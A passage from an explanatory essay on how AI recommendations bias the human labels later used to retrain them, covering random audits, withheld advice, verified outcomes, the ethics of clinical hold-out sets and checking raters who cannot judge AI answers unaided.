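Subtracting the second from the first gives a = 0.9, and dividing 2% by 1 − a gives h = 20%.

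This is an inefficient way to learn h when most people copy the recommendation. If the office showed "let through" on 500 claims and "flag" on the other 9,500, its estimate of h would be within about 10 points, compared with 3.5 points if it withheld the recommendation on the same 500. The method also assumes that people copy both recommendations equally often. And it requires the office to show advice that contradicts its own model, which is hard to justify except on borderline claims.

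Random choices are more useful when the problem is missing cases. Suppose caseworkers normally open only flagged claims, but the office also opens a random 2% of the 10,000 unflagged ones. If 10 of these 200 contain errors, each represents 50, so the office estimates that 500 of the unflagged claims contain errors. The policing correction similarly gives less weight to discoveries from places that police visit more often. The claims estimate is imprecise because it relies on only 10 errors, and the true total could easily be 200 or 900.

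The evidence that randomness helps recommender systems is mostly theoretical. Pedreschi and colleagues describe a mathematical study in which randomness in users' choices and a larger pool of items slowed the narrowing of users' interests. In the benefits office, randomness only provides data for correcting the model, and someone still has to correct it.

**Sampling-like outputs** come from a model with some built-in randomness, which recommends each option in proportion to its share of the labels instead of always recommending the most common one. This removes the threshold above which a mistake locks in, but correcting the model still requires fresh human judgement.

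A drawback of sampling is that two claimants with identical claims could get different recommendations by chance. An office could instead show caseworkers the proportion of similar claims that were flagged, such as "caseworkers flagged 74% of similar claims". That would treat identical claims alike, but it might push caseworkers towards the majority just as strongly.

### Using verified outcomes

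All the methods so far recover what people would have decided, which may be wrong. Where the office can find out the correct answer, it should use that instead. Sühr and colleagues recommend that outside experts verify medical diagnoses, or that hospitals follow up with patients to see whether the diagnosis was right. At a minimum, they want developers to train only on decisions they have good reason to trust.

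An office must choose that trusted subset carefully. If it trusted decisions on which the caseworker and the system agreed, it would include every decision the caseworker had copied from the system. Appeal rulings are more independent, but they cover only people who appeal, and hardly anyone appeals a decision to pay them.

Fully investigating a random sample of all claims, flagged or not, avoids both problems. This is expensive, so the office may have too few results to train a model, but it can still use them to test one. In the earlier illustration, caseworkers' labels barely distinguished a model that was right in 80% of cases from one that was right in 95%. With 300 full investigations, the office would measure the first model's accuracy to within about 4.5 percentage points and the second's to within about 2.5, so it could easily tell them apart. Thomas and colleagues similarly recommend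 checking whether labels predict the outcome they are supposed to represent.

Patient outcomes are a poor basis for retraining a clinical tool if the tool has already changed them, and Davis and colleagues consider how to retrain on such data an open research question. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that developers can't simply train on patients who had a score but no treatment. Doctors often leave those patients untreated because their scores are low, so the untreated patients differ from the rest.

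### The ethics and expense of withholding advice

Withholding a recommendation can harm the person it concerns. The pre-eclampsia figures imply that there would be about 15 to 35 more cases among the held-out women than if their doctors had used the score. Later patients would get most of the benefit of withholding the scores.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, examine this conflict. A doctor who has an accurate score ought to use it for the patient in front of her. But if every doctor does so, the next version of the score may be less accurate for everyone, including patients whose risk it will underestimate. They compare three ways to choose the held-out patients:

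| Method | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Random patients, without individual consent | The sample represents the population | Doctors withhold useful information from people who never agreed to it |
| Whole hospitals or areas, at random | Doctors can treat all their own patients alike | Care depends on where people live, and the areas may differ |
| Volunteers | Patients choose for themselves | Volunteers differ from other patients, so the next model may be worse |

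Chislett and colleagues point out that held-out patients lack only the score and can still have any treatment their doctor recommends. They also argue that consent would not justify exposing people to serious harm. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in some settings nobody should go without a score, even though the developer must then accept a worse model. They think hold-out sets are easier to defend for conditions such as tooth decay, where ordinary care often works well.

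The objection assumes that the advice is good, but an office with a feedback loop doesn't know whether it is. If the system wrongly recommends flagging 500 valid shared-flat claims, caseworkers flag 460 of them when they see the recommendation and about 100 when it is withheld. If the system correctly recommends letting those claims through, caseworkers who see the recommendation flag only 10, so withholding it causes 90 needless investigations. The office can't tell in advance whether withholding recommendations will prevent needless investigations or cause them. That is a strong argument for a small trial, with a plan to stop it if the recommendations prove valuable.

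*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested withholding only the recommendations about which the model was unsure. This reduced the harm from automation bias overall but increased false negatives, meaning cases in which clinicians missed a problem. It would also give the office unassisted labels only for cases the model is unsure about, and none for the mistakes it makes with confidence.

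Blind second review avoids the ethical problem by shifting the burden to the office. If a claim takes half an hour to read, reviewing 500 takes a caseworker 250 hours. When a mistake could make someone lose their home or their health, the office should generally spend that time. When mistakes are minor and easy to reverse, withholding takes less time and is hard to object to.

### When nobody can judge unaided

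Unassisted labels are useful for training only if unaided people are reasonably good at the task. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases and its operators would be right in 60% without it. A model that learnt to reproduce their unassisted labels exactly would be far worse than the one it replaced. The same test would still measure how much the operators copy the system, but the office should not adjust the system towards their judgement.

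Raters who check long technical answers from a chatbot may be in this position, and more people could be soon. One response is to give them evidence instead of a verdict. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment, evidence alone apparently did not mislead people. The AI still influences the raters' labels by choosing the evidence, but the labels depend less on its conclusion.

A developer can also plant known errors in tasks nobody can do from scratch. For example, the developer might change one step in a calculation that specialists have already verified, then see whether raters who have the AI's help find the change. This measures how well raters catch errors the developer thought of, which may be easier to catch than the system's own.

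Outcomes can sometimes replace human judgement altogether. A hospital finds out within months which women develop pre-eclampsia, so a system can learn to predict it from those outcomes instead of from doctors' guesses. But if people can't judge the answers unaided, specialists can't verify them and the outcome is never observed, the developer has no independent data to train on, and collecting more approvals won't provide any.
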